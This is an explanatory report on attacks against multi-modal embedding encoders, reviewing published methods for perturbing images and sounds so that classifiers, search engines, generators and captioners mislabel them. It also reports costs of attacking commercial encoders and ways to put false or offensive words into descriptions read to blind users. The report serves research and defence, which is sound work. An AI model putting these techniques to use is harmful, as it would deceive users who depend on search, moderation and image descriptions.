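# Security risks of embedding-based pipelines: how a corrupted embedding misleads search, classification, moderation and image description

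## How embedding pipelines work and where they can be corrupted

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound clip. A model called an encoder produces it, and a good encoder gives nearby vectors to inputs with similar meanings. A multi-modal encoder does this across several kinds of input, or modalities. In its vector space, a photograph of a dog is close to other photographs of dogs, the words "a photo of a dog" and a recording of barking. Programs that use these vectors are called downstream applications, and they can include search engines, classifiers, moderation filters, captioning tools and image generators.

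Sharing one encoder saves work, but a corrupted embedding can then cause errors in every application that uses it, even if the application's own code has no flaws. An embedding is corrupted when it misrepresents its input because someone tampered with the input, a stored collection of vectors or the encoder itself.

Multi-modal encoders are now ordinary commercial products. Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, announced a Google encoder that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one space. Google offers it for search, classification and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents or images found by an embedding search. Amazon's rival encoder accepts the same five kinds of input (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, 2025). On 30 November 2026, Mistral released a smaller encoder for images, video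 and text. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the model and inspect its parameters. According to Xie (2026), in *OpenEmbed*, the industry labs with leading encoders do not publish their full training data and code, whether they sell access or give the weights away. A developer who builds on one of these encoders therefore usually cannot fully check how it was trained.

### Two stages joined by a vector

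Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, write the usual pipeline as two steps:

- e = θ(x), where the encoder θ turns the input x into an embedding e;
- y = φ(e), where the application φ turns the embedding into an output y, such as a label, a caption or a list of search results.

The application φ receives only the embedding e. Unless the developer passes the original file along separately, φ has no pixels or sound to compare with the embedding, and no record of which modality it came from.

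Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *ImageBind*, which describes Meta's encoder of the same name for images, text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. They took Detic, an existing program that finds objects in a picture from the embedding of a word, and gave it the embedding of a dog's bark instead. Detic located the dog. They made the same swap in a copy of the image generator DALL-E 2, which then drew plausible pictures from sounds. Nobody had retrained either program or built it to accept audio. These were demonstrations on chosen examples, without success rates, but they show that φ needs only a vector in the right region of the space.

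### How training places the vectors

Closeness in these spaces usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The alignment between an input and some text, image or sound is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

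Encoders get their geometry from contrastive training. The best-known example is CLIP, the OpenAI encoder for images and text that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Training goes through the pairs in batches of N = 32,768. The encoders embed every image and every caption in the batch and compute the similarity of each image to each caption. N of these combinations are real pairs. The other N² − N, more than a billion, are mismatches. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the mismatches. For image i, with image vector uᵢ and caption vectors vⱼ, the quantity to minimise is

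Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of all the captions in the batch. A matching term gives the probability of the right image for a given caption.

A small temperature τ magnifies small differences in similarity, and CLIP's τ ended up at 0.01. At that value, a caption that leads a rival by 0.05 in cosine similarity gets e⁵, or about 148, times the rival's probability. A real pair can therefore satisfy the training objective by being slightly closer than the alternatives, even if it isn't close in absolute terms.

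The earlier CLIP model uses one network for images and another for text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that handles every modality and outputs vectors of up to 3,072 numbers. Like CLIP, it is trained with a contrastive loss on cosine similarity.

An embedding space can also link modalities that never appeared together in training. For ImageBind, Girdhar and colleagues took image and text encoders pretrained on captioned pictures and kept them fixed. They then trained an audio encoder on videos, pulling each sound's embedding towards that of the accompanying images. This moved barking towards pictures of dogs, which already lay near the word "dog", so barking ended up near the word too. On a test with 50 classes of everyday sounds, ImageBind matched 66.9% of clips to the right text label without training on any sound–text pairs. Random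 guessing gets under 3%, and AudioCLIP, which did train on text labels for sounds, scored 68.6%. Researchers call this indirect linking emergent alignment, and it gives an attacker routes between modalities that no developer deliberately trained.

### Picking the nearest vector

Zero-shot classification sorts inputs into classes the model wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The developer puts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}", embeds the phrases and gives each new image the label whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

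Embedding search works almost identically. As Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, set it out, the service stores the embeddings of its collection in advance. When a query arrives, the service embeds it, computes its cosine similarity to every stored item, sorts the items and returns the top k. Both tasks come down to one operation:

choose the j that maximises cos(e, cⱼ)

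The candidates cⱼ are label phrases in classification and stored items in search. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) define the attack as successful if the chosen target scores higher than every other candidate. The target does not need to reach a minimum score. A developer can add a minimum, but it must be low enough for genuine matches to pass, and genuine matches across modalities often score low.

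Captioners and image generators instead use a trained decoder to turn the whole vector into text or a picture. ClipCap, a captioner that Sawai and Zhou tested, uses a small network to convert a 512-number image embedding into a ten-token opening, from which the language model GPT-2 writes the caption. A narrow lead over rival labels may not be enough to control such output. In Sawai and Zhou's experiments, attacks on captioning did not become steadily more successful as alignment with the target increased.

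### The modality gap, and why a small move can be enough

CLIP gives a picture and its caption clearly different vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image vectors occupy one region of the space and its text vectors another, a separation they named the modality gap. All the vectors have length 1, and the average image vector lies 0.82 away from the average text vector.

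Liang and colleagues gave two causes for the gap between image and text embeddings. A network with random starting weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two separate encoders start in different cones. Contrastive training then keeps them apart. When the team removed almost all of the starting gap and trained on captioned photographs, training still produced a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 for a model that started with the usual gap.

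Later work attributes the gap more to training. *It's Not a Modality Gap*, a 2024 paper, argues that the gap comes from contrastive training and has little to do with the modalities. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) tested this in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on two altered views of the same handwritten digits, so there was only one modality and no initial gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors still separated enough that a linear classifier could always identify which encoder had produced a vector. The separation disappeared at temperatures above roughly 0.09.

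However, when Mager and colleagues raised the temperature to close the gap while fine-tuning CLIP, the share of images whose correct caption ranked first fell from 75.8% to 49.7%. A modified loss cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 without changing that share.

The gap directly affects search. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested indexes containing both images and texts and found that items in the query's own modality ranked ahead of relevant items in the other. This implies that an attacker who moved an image's vector into the text region could help that image outrank unaltered images in text searches. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) reports a similar preference in newer encoders that use one network for all modalities, but attributes it to the models' internal workings rather than to the geometric gap.

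Genuine matches are weak and score only a little higher than wrong ones, which helps an attacker. In the illusions paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the average alignment between ImageNet pictures and their correct labels at 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP, compared with 0.09 and 0.07 for randomly chosen labels.

In a simplified embedding space with three dimensions, the label "cat" could have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "dog" the vector (0, 1, 0). The third number represents whatever all images share and no label has, which is a simple version of the modality gap.

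| Image vector | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "dog" | Label assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.10, 0.95) | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| (0.10, 0.30, 0.95) | 0.10 | 0.30 | dog |

The two images get different labels, yet their cosine similarity is 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Because the first image matches "cat" weakly, its vector has to turn only a little over 8 degrees before the labels tie. If it had matched "cat" strongly, with a vector such as (0.95, 0.10, 0.30), the vector would have had to turn about 37 degrees.

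The example doesn't show how far a given change to the pixels moves the vector. That distance depends on the encoder and has to be measured by experiment. On ImageBind and AudioCLIP, changes too small for people to notice were more than enough.

### Three places to tamper

An attacker can corrupt an embedding at the moment of use by altering an image or sound before it reaches the encoder. The encoder and the application still run as designed. The altered file is called an adversarial illusion if it seems unchanged to people but its embedding is close to a target the attacker chose. The attack corrupts only that file's embedding, but it affects every application that uses the embedding. Attackers have many opportunities because assistants, recommenders and search tools routinely process web pages, messages and posts from strangers.

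Attackers can also corrupt the stored index. Search services embed their collections ahead of time, and many collections accept public contributions, so an attacker may only need to list a product or post a picture. The item then misleads users who make ordinary queries, until someone removes it. An adversarial hub, for example, is an item altered to appear in the results of very many unrelated searches. Someone with write access to the database could replace the vectors directly, without needing an altered file.

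Tampering with the encoder's training has the widest effect because it reaches every developer who adopts the encoder. An attacker who controls some of the training data, or who distributes a doctored model, can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

A single attack can pass through more than one of these points. A hub, for example, starts as an altered image and causes harm once it is in the index, so a service could in principle catch it at upload or in a later audit of the collection.

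### The modality the application never handles

In a cross-modal attack, the attacker alters a file in one modality (the source modality) so that it takes on the meaning of content in another (the target modality). Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility application that produces spoken descriptions of images. The attacker chooses a target sentence and alters an image until its embedding is close to the sentence's. The application cannot accept text, but the attack does not require it to. The example is a thought experiment that the team did not test on such an application.

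The altered file must be of a kind that the encoder accepts, so an attacker who wants to mislead a pipeline that takes images has to supply an image. The target can be of another kind, such as a sentence. The attacker can embed that sentence on a private copy of the encoder, or through the vendor's public interface, and then alter the image so that its embedding is close to the sentence's. Text is a convenient target because an attacker can write any sentence, including one that no existing picture illustrates.

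A photo-sharing site might embed each upload once, store the vector, and let its search and recommendation programs use that vector for years. If someone uploaded an image altered to corrupt its embedding, those programs would use the corrupted vector without ever opening the image. A rule that forbids text input would not protect them, because no text arrives, and neither would a check on file formats, because the altered image is still a valid image.

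## One altered image or sound that misleads several applications

In the illusions paper (USENIX Security 2024), Zhang and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move an embedding by slightly changing a file. They attacked two open research encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, and one commercial encoder, Amazon's Titan. They then tested how the resulting embeddings affected classifiers, search tools and generators.

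### Moving an embedding towards a target

The attacker starts with an ordinary file x, such as a photograph, and a target y, such as a sentence. The attack looks for a small change δ that solves this problem:

minimise 1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel or sound value i

The quantity is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The perturbation bound ε limits the change to any single value. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, so a bound of 1/255 lets it change by up to one step, and a bound of 16/255 by up to sixteen steps, about 6% of the range.

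The formula contains the encoder θ but no downstream application φ, so the attacker doesn't have to know which programs will use the embedding.

To find δ, the team used projected gradient descent, a standard technique for attacking neural networks. Someone who has the encoder's parameters can calculate the gradient, which lists how the quantity above would change if each pixel value rose or fell slightly. The method moves every value a small step in the direction that brings the embedding closer to the target, pulls back any value that has passed the bound, recalculates the gradient and repeats. One pixel has almost no influence on the embedding, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the method makes their small effects add up.

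### Closer than a genuine match

For image classification, the team took 100 ImageNet pictures and gave each a random target label. The attack succeeded if the target label ranked first.

| Image and label compared | ImageBind alignment | Label ranked first | AudioCLIP alignment | Label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture, correct label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered picture, random target | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
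| Altered within 1/255, target | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Altered within 4/255, target | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Altered within 16/255, target | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 made pictures match a false label about twice as strongly as genuine pictures match their true ones. In ImageBind's embedding space, a genuine picture is about 73 degrees from its true label. The altered pictures were about 55 degrees from the false label with one-step changes, and 17 degrees with changes of up to 16 steps. They also received the false label more reliably than unaltered pictures received the correct one.

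Contrastive training only requires the embeddings of a genuine pair to be closer than those of mismatched pairs, whereas the attacker optimises closeness directly and can push it well beyond the level that genuine pairs reach. A filter that requires a minimum alignment score would therefore reject genuine images before altered ones.

### Sounds and thermal images

The same method worked on sound. The team altered AudioSet clips to match the wrong text label. When each sound value could change by at most 0.05, ImageBind gave 100% of clips the target label and AudioCLIP gave it to 99%. At a limit of 0.005, the rates were 13% and 93%, but those two figures aren't directly comparable. ImageBind receives sound as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is over time, while AudioCLIP receives the waveform, so the same limit allows a different kind of change.

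ImageBind learns to link sounds and texts only indirectly, through images, and genuine clips have an alignment of only 0.11 with their labels. The attack still reached an alignment of 0.78 with the perturbation bounded at 0.05.

In the audio retrieval test, an altered clip served as the query and the system returned the closest caption. ImageBind returned the attacker's caption first for 48% of clips when the alteration was bounded at 0.01, and for 99% at 0.05. It returned the correct caption first for only 13% of unaltered clips.

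The smallest changes had less effect on thermal images. The test had two labels, "Person" and "Street", and ImageBind mislabelled 32% of unaltered images. With a bound of 1/255, the error rate rose only to 39%, but it reached 87% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. The team suggests that thermal images are harder to manipulate because they have one channel, compared with three in colour images, so the attacker has fewer values to change.

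### Generated pictures and text

Generating an image is a harder test of the attack than choosing a label from a list. The team passed ImageBind embeddings to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from them, and used a separate image classifier to label the results. When inputs were altered by at most 16/255, the attacker's label was the classifier's first choice for 64% of the pictures and among its first five for 92%. Pictures generated from unaltered inputs matched their original label less often, at 42% for the first choice and 64% for the first five.

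When applied to the altered inputs themselves, the same classifier gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the alteration, and gave none of them the attacker's label. The alteration redirected ImageBind almost completely but had little effect on a model that processed the pixels independently of ImageBind.

For text generation, the team used PandaGPT, a language model that answers questions about ImageBind embeddings. They altered thermal street images to match the sentence "A criminal with a gun". PandaGPT handles thermal embeddings poorly, so they fed these images through ImageBind's encoder for ordinary photographs. They then asked PandaGPT what was in each image, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer described anything unsafe. The share of unsafe answers was 64% according to the paper's text and 68% according to its table, compared with zero for unaltered images.

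The paper gives individual examples of one altered file misleading several applications. In one, an altered recording misleads a classifier, an image generator and a text generator. The success rates come from separate tests of each application, and the paper does not report how many files misled all of them.

### Attacks prepared on a different encoder

All these results assume a white-box attacker, who has the encoder's parameters. That is realistic for open models. If a company keeps its encoder private, the attacker can try a transfer attack. They alter the image to mislead a model they can inspect, called a surrogate, and then use the altered image against the private encoder.

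The team's surrogates included two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. One is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The other is a ResNet, an older design that slides small filters across the image. The table shows how often images altered within a bound of 16/255 received the target label.

| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet |
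|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP versions | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

ImageBind's developers built it on a ViT version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP's developers started from a ResNet version, so each model forms a family with the CLIP version it came from. An image altered to mislead one model in a family nearly always misled the other, but almost never misled models outside the family.

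In the last row, the team optimised each image against both OpenCLIP versions by averaging their losses. The 100% scores on the OpenCLIP models don't count as transfer, since the attacker had both models. The scores on ImageBind and AudioCLIP do count, but each of those encoders is closely related to one of the surrogates. The experiment therefore shows that one set of pixel changes can mislead encoders of two different designs at once, but not that the changes would transfer to a third.

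The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that its developers released for compatibility with CLIP. The final version was an exception within the ResNet family. The altered images did not transfer to it, probably because further training had moved it away from CLIP's space. This suggests that extensive retraining can break a transfer attack, but one encoder is weak evidence for a general rule.

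### Querying Amazon's Titan

An attacker who can send images to an encoder and read the embeddings that come back can attack it without gradients. The team adapted the Square attack, which randomly changes square patches of an image and keeps the changes that improve a score. Their score rewarded closeness to the target label and penalised closeness to other labels. They misled ImageBind's classifier on 98% of images after an average of 18,942 queries, and AudioCLIP's on 100% after an average of 4,112.

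The query-based attack succeeded on 30% of images against Titan, whose design Amazon keeps private. A hybrid attack, which started the search from images already altered using the OpenCLIP surrogates, raised the success rate to 42%. Only 3% of those starting images worked against Titan without further changes. The test used 50 images, so the improvement amounts to about six images and could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat test.

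Titan also resisted the attack better when measured by how closely images aligned with their labels. Genuine images scored 0.47, while altered images scored only 0.40 against their target labels, or 0.42 with the warm start. The finding that altered images can match a target more closely than genuine ones therefore applies to the two research encoders, not to Titan. The team guessed that Titan might derive partly from CLIP, which would help explain why the warm start worked, but could not check this.

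The attack was cheap. Amazon charged $0.00006 per query at the time, and the attack took an average of 20,919 queries per image, which cost about $1.26. The warm start reduced that to 18,019 queries, or $1.08.

Those averages probably exclude failures. The team allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, and if the 70% of attempts that failed had all run to that limit, counting them would have put the average above 70,000. On that assumption, each failure would cost $6, and an attacker would spend about $15 per successful image without the warm start and about $9 with it. That is still little money for anyone with a commercial motive, though a provider might notice a customer who submits tens of thousands of nearly identical pictures.

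### How much alignment an application requires

The query-based attack stopped as soon as the target label ranked first, which showed how little alignment is needed to mislead a classifier. On ImageBind, the altered images had an average alignment of 0.26 with their targets, slightly below that of genuine pairs, yet they misled the classifier 98% of the time.

The same images failed against the image generator, BindDiffusion. The classifier ranked the attacker's label first for none of the pictures generated from them, and in its top five for only 3%. When the team let the search use all 100,000 queries, alignment rose to 0.37 and those figures increased to 38% and 58%. Sawai and Zhou later found a similar pattern with gradient-based attacks on ImageBind, where success against BindDiffusion rose from 24% at an alignment of 0.3 to 81% at 0.7.

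Access to the encoder therefore affects which applications an attacker can mislead. An attacker limited to queries can mislead a classifier fairly quickly but needs a much longer search to control a generator, while one who has the encoder's parameters can directly reach the higher alignment that a generator requires.

### Aiming at a picture instead of a sentence

In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed a variant called CrossFire. The attacker uses an image generator to turn the target sentence into a picture, then alters the source image until its embedding is close to the picture's. The attack minimises the squared distance between the two normalised embeddings. This distance equals 2 − 2cos, so minimising it also maximises cosine similarity, and the main difference from the illusions method is the choice of target.

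Their reason was the modality gap. In ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with a generated picture of a tiger, but only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger". A vector placed near the words falls where photographs normally don't, so a program built for image embeddings may handle it badly.

On ImageNet images altered by at most 16/255, CrossFire led BindDiffusion to draw the target in 98% of cases, compared with 51% for the illusions method. PandaGPT's text mentioned the target in 87% of cases, compared with 47%. This test was easy because every image had the same target, a tiger, and the classifier chose among only ten labels. When the target was "A dog is playing ball", 56% of the generated pictures showed both the dog and the ball, and 14% of the texts mentioned both.

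CrossFire does much worse when an application compares images with text. A separate group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested it on three encoders at a bound of 8/255 in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. It succeeded in an average of 35% of classification tests and in none of the text-to-image searches. The illusions method succeeded in 93% and 46%, respectively.

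The modality gap may explain both sets of results. An image that imitates a picture of a tiger can match the word "tiger" about as well as real tiger pictures do, which isn't enough to outrank them in a search. An image aimed at the word can match it far better. But BindDiffusion and PandaGPT use components trained on image embeddings, so an embedding that resembles an ordinary picture's suits them better. An attacker who wants to mislead several applications with one file may have to compromise between matching the word and imitating a picture.

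### Aiming at a concept instead of one phrase

Another weakness of the illusions method is that the attacker has to guess how users will word their searches. Someone who wants an image to appear in searches for elephants can align it with "A photo of an elephant", but users might type "A walking elephant" instead. In an example from the 2025 paper, an image that ranked first for the exact phrase ranked much lower for the similar one.

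That paper's method, Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA), replaces the single target with many likely phrasings. The attacker maximises the average similarity to all of them:

(1/N) Σⱼ cos(v, tⱼ) = v · t̄

Here v is the altered image's embedding, the tⱼ are the embeddings of N phrasings, and t̄ is the average of the tⱼ. Both v and the tⱼ are scaled to length 1. The best direction for v is that of t̄, which usually isn't the direction of any real sentence's embedding. A single phrasing is a good substitute for the average when the phrasings are similar, as class labels tend to be, but not when they vary widely, as search queries do. A second term can keep v close to the embeddings of ordinary images of the same concept, which makes the altered image less conspicuous.

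The results fit this account. When the attacker didn't know the exact target text, PTA raised average classification success only from 93% to 98%, but it raised search success from 46% to 78%. When the attacker knew only the keyword "boat", PTA's altered images ranked first in 70% of searches on ImageBind, compared with 12.5% for the illusions method.

The phrasings in the main tests came from the same datasets as the queries, which favours the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues took the phrasings from a different dataset, PTA's search success rate on ImageBind fell from 56% to 44%, still well above the illusions method's 4% under the same conditions.

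Another experiment tested whether an image aligned with texts and pictures would also match sounds it had never been compared with. In principle, an attack on a shared embedding space should reach modalities that the attacker can't use, but this one mostly did not. PTA succeeded in 11% to 18% of classification tests with sound targets, depending on the encoder. In searches that used a sound as the query, it succeeded 40% of the time on LanguageBind but only 9% on ImageBind. An attacker has much better odds when aiming at the right modality directly than when relying on the shared space to transfer the attack.

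These attacks worked poorly on text. PTA succeeded 37% of the time in classification and 24% in retrieval when changing up to 10% of the tokens in a caption. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word or part of one, which leaves far fewer options.

### Newer encoders and commercial products

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are old by current standards, though Sawai and Zhou still used ImageBind and a version of CLIP in their 2026 experiments. The PTA experiments added two later open encoders, LanguageBind and One-PEACE. In white-box attacks on searches of the photograph collection MS-COCO, PTA succeeded 87% of the time on LanguageBind, 71% on ImageBind and 31% on One-PEACE. One-PEACE spreads its embeddings more widely within each modality, which the PTA team thinks makes it harder to match one image with many phrasings. Keeping the weights private would not have protected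 LanguageBind, since a PTA attacker limited to 20,000 queries still succeeded in half of the MS-COCO searches.

The evidence on transfer has become less clear. With a bound of 8/255 and a single surrogate, the PTA team found that the illusions method transferred in 25% to 35% of cases for every pair of encoders they tried, related or not. The 2023 experiments, which used twice the bound, found nearly 100% transfer within encoder families and almost none between them. The tighter bound could explain the weaker transfer between related encoders, but it can't explain the stronger transfer between unrelated ones.

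Attacks designed to transfer between models have reached commercial products. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) prepared an attack using one public CLIP model, without querying the target systems. They computed a single pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 16/255 and pushes any picture towards the label "hen". They added it to 100 ImageNet pictures and submitted each by hand to image search engines and chat models.

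| Product | Success, broad count | Success, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu image search | 84% | above 40% |
| JD image search | 79% | above 40% |
| Taobao image search | 68% | above 40% |
| Google image search | 53% | above 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 16% |

The broad count includes search results that resembled a hen or came from a similar category, and chat model answers that named both the original object and a hen. The strict count includes only results or answers that gave the hen alone. GPT-4o recognised the hen as an unnatural overlay in 24% of cases. Ten volunteers with expertise in such attacks judged the alteration invisible in 64.5% of pictures at this bound.

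Xu and colleagues also tried the illusions method in a case study. It worked on BindDiffusion and PandaGPT but failed on GPT-4 and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3. Their other experiments suggest that it failed because the basic method optimises only closeness to a target on one encoder, which is a weak basis for attacking a different one. Their own method rotates, shifts and partly covers the picture at random during optimisation, so that the pattern can't depend on details of one surrogate. It also pushes the picture away from other labels, not just towards the target. Against ordinary ImageNet classifiers, at a looser bound of 32/255, this method succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. Success fell to 12% or less without the random transformations, and to between 14% and 25% without the other labels.

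Other work also suggests that reusing well-known encoders is dangerous. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that aligns an image's embedding with a target in an open vision encoder, causing chat models to describe a military tank as an ambulance. *ADVEDM* (2025) reports that attacks prepared jointly on four encoders still worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, although success was roughly 20% to 30% lower than when attackers had partial knowledge of the model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) applies the hybrid approach to chat models, with an attack that can use a commercial model's text answers to guide changes computed on open surrogates.

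However, these products return answers rather than embeddings. A chat model's answer can show that an altered image changed its interpretation, but not how the embedding changed or whether the same image could mislead other programs. The closest newer evidence on commercial embeddings concerns text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that attacks with adversarial text succeeded on eight embedding models, including proprietary ones that customers can only query.

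None of the image and sound attacks described here targeted Gemini Embedding 2 or Amazon's Nova encoder. The 42% figure for Titan is a poor estimate for either, since both are newer and a different design could make the attack easier or harder. Customers could measure the risk by repeating the query-based test on the encoder they plan to use, which would cost a few dollars per image if prices are similar to Titan's.

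## Image descriptions for people who cannot check the image

In Zhang and colleagues' thought experiment, an accessibility application describes images aloud. A sighted user could notice that a description didn't match the picture, but many people who rely on such an application can't. The team did not test such an application, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on captioning models and commercial chat models, and from studies of how blind people use image descriptions.

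### From an altered image to a spoken sentence

In the simplest design, the application has three stages:

1. An encoder turns the image into an embedding.
2. A caption decoder turns the embedding into text.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the text aloud.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a flooded road so that its embedding is close to that of a sentence about a dry, empty road. The decoder then generates a description of a dry, empty road, and the synthesiser reads it aloud. Both can be working correctly, because the error is already in the embedding.

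The decoder is the uncertain step because it generates its own sentence, which may differ from the attacker's. The earlier test on PandaGPT counted any answer that described something unsafe as a success, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could make the system speak a chosen sentence.

### Why captions are harder to control than labels

Let z be the altered image's embedding, t the target's and c any other candidate's. A classifier or search engine ranks the target first if, for every c,

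z · (t − c) > 0

The choice of label depends only on the differences between the candidates' scores. Text labels all lie in the text region of the space, so moving z towards or away from that region changes all their scores by similar amounts and should rarely change which label wins.

A caption decoder generates text from the embedding instead of using it to compare candidates. In the ClipCap captioners that Sawai and Zhou tested, a small network converts the whole embedding into ten vectors that go at the start of GPT-2's input. Any part of the embedding can therefore affect the wording, including the part that doesn't affect a ranking. The network learned this conversion from embeddings of ordinary photographs, so it may convert embeddings from other regions of the space poorly.

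In one example, Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of a barking dog to match the target more and more closely. The applications' output changed as the match improved, until they treated the recording as a classical concert. However, Sawai and Zhou found that making the match as close as possible isn't always the best way to control a caption.

### GapAttack

Sawai and Zhou designed GapAttack to control where the altered image's embedding lies relative to the modality gap, as well as how close it is to the target. They first average the embeddings of many ordinary images and of many texts. The direction from the image average to the text average is the modality axis:

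ĝ = (average text embedding − average image embedding) / (length of that difference)

The attack then looks for a change to the image, within the perturbation bound, that solves

maximise z · t + λ (t − z) · ĝ

The first term is the usual alignment with the target. The second increases as the embedding moves along the axis from the target towards the side where images normally lie. Since t and ĝ are fixed, the expression equals z · (t − λĝ) plus a constant. In effect, GapAttack aligns z with the target sentence's embedding after shifting that embedding back towards the images.

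The weight λ sets the size of the shift. Ordinary images occupy a narrow band along the axis. Sawai and Zhou chose λ so that altered images with an alignment of 0.5 had the same average position as unaltered ones. The resulting λ was 0.5 for a version of CLIP and 0.4 for ImageBind. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters and some ordinary images and texts, but not access to the captioner.

In the main experiment, Sawai and Zhou altered 350 photographs and gave each a random target from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used the CLIP encoder and two versions of ClipCap, one trained on MS-COCO and the other on Conceptual Captions. The table gives each attack's success at the alignment level where it worked best.

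| Attack | Target label ranked first | Captions, MS-COCO version | Captions, Conceptual Captions version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 100% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Alignment and a random direction | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| GapAttack | 100% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

All three attacks misled the classifier almost every time, as the ranking formula would suggest, but they differed widely on captions. Replacing the modality axis with a random direction gave worse captions than alignment alone, so the gain depends on the axis itself. In each of four captioning tests, GapAttack outperformed the best of the illusions method, CrossFire and PTA, by between 1.0 and 9.2 percentage points.

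These percentages overstate how often a listener would hear the attacker's description. Sawai and Zhou compared each caption with all 1,000 class names and counted a success if the target was among the ten closest, a criterion that about 2% of unaltered images also met. They also used a perturbation bound of 32/255, twice the level in most of the earlier experiments, and picked the best alignment level after seeing the results.

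GapAttack's best results on both captioners came at an alignment of only 0.5. In a test of 100 images on ImageBind, captioning success for the alignment-only attack rose from 22% at an alignment of 0.3 to 48% at 0.6, then fell to 45% at 0.7, a drop of three images that could be chance. GapAttack kept improving over the same range, from 24% to 56%. In image searches on ImageBind, which rank candidates, GapAttack beat the alignment-only attack at three of nine alignment levels and did worse at five.

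Sawai and Zhou tested a captioner trained on text embeddings and found that the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time with embeddings on the image side of the gap and 57.4% with embeddings on the text side. This suggests that learning from images is not the full explanation for why captioners handle image-like embeddings better. If it were, a captioner trained on text embeddings should have been easier to mislead with embeddings on the text side. The modality axis clearly affects captions, but the reason remains uncertain.

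### One pattern for any image

An attacker who has the whole captioner, not just its encoder, can optimise the caption directly. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) did this with BLIP, Salesforce's open captioning model. The attack produces a single pattern that can be added to any picture, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the calculation for each one.

Parekh found the patches to which BLIP's attention layers gave the most weight across 20 photographs. He then adjusted the pixels in those patches to make BLIP more likely to write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. He tested the pattern on 50 unseen MS-COCO images. For ordinary words such as "balloon" and "pillow", the average success rate was 52% with three altered patches, 84% with five and 94% with seven. Seven patches cover about 1.2% of the image. With seven patches, the rate was 96% for insults and 95% for offensive slang.

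Parekh chose the slang because people use it to get past keyword filters. An accessibility application that runs its decoder's captions through such a filter before synthesising speech might still read the slang aloud. However, he measured only how often the attack succeeded and did not run the captions through a filter.

The targets were single words or short terms, and the attack didn't always replace the rest of the description. For example, an image with three altered patches was captioned "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", where "bottle" was the attacker's word. Adding a false object to an accurate description gives the attacker less control than dictating the whole sentence, but it could be harder for a listener to detect.

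CaptionFool shows why perturbation bounds matter less when the user can't see the image. The method it adapts doesn't limit how much pixels can change inside a chosen patch, so it leaves small noisy squares that a sighted person might notice. A blind user can't see them, so an attacker targeting only that user could make much larger changes than the usual bounds allow. The main limitation is that Parekh tested only BLIP, with full access to its parameters, and left newer models for later work.

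### Assistants built on large multi-modal models

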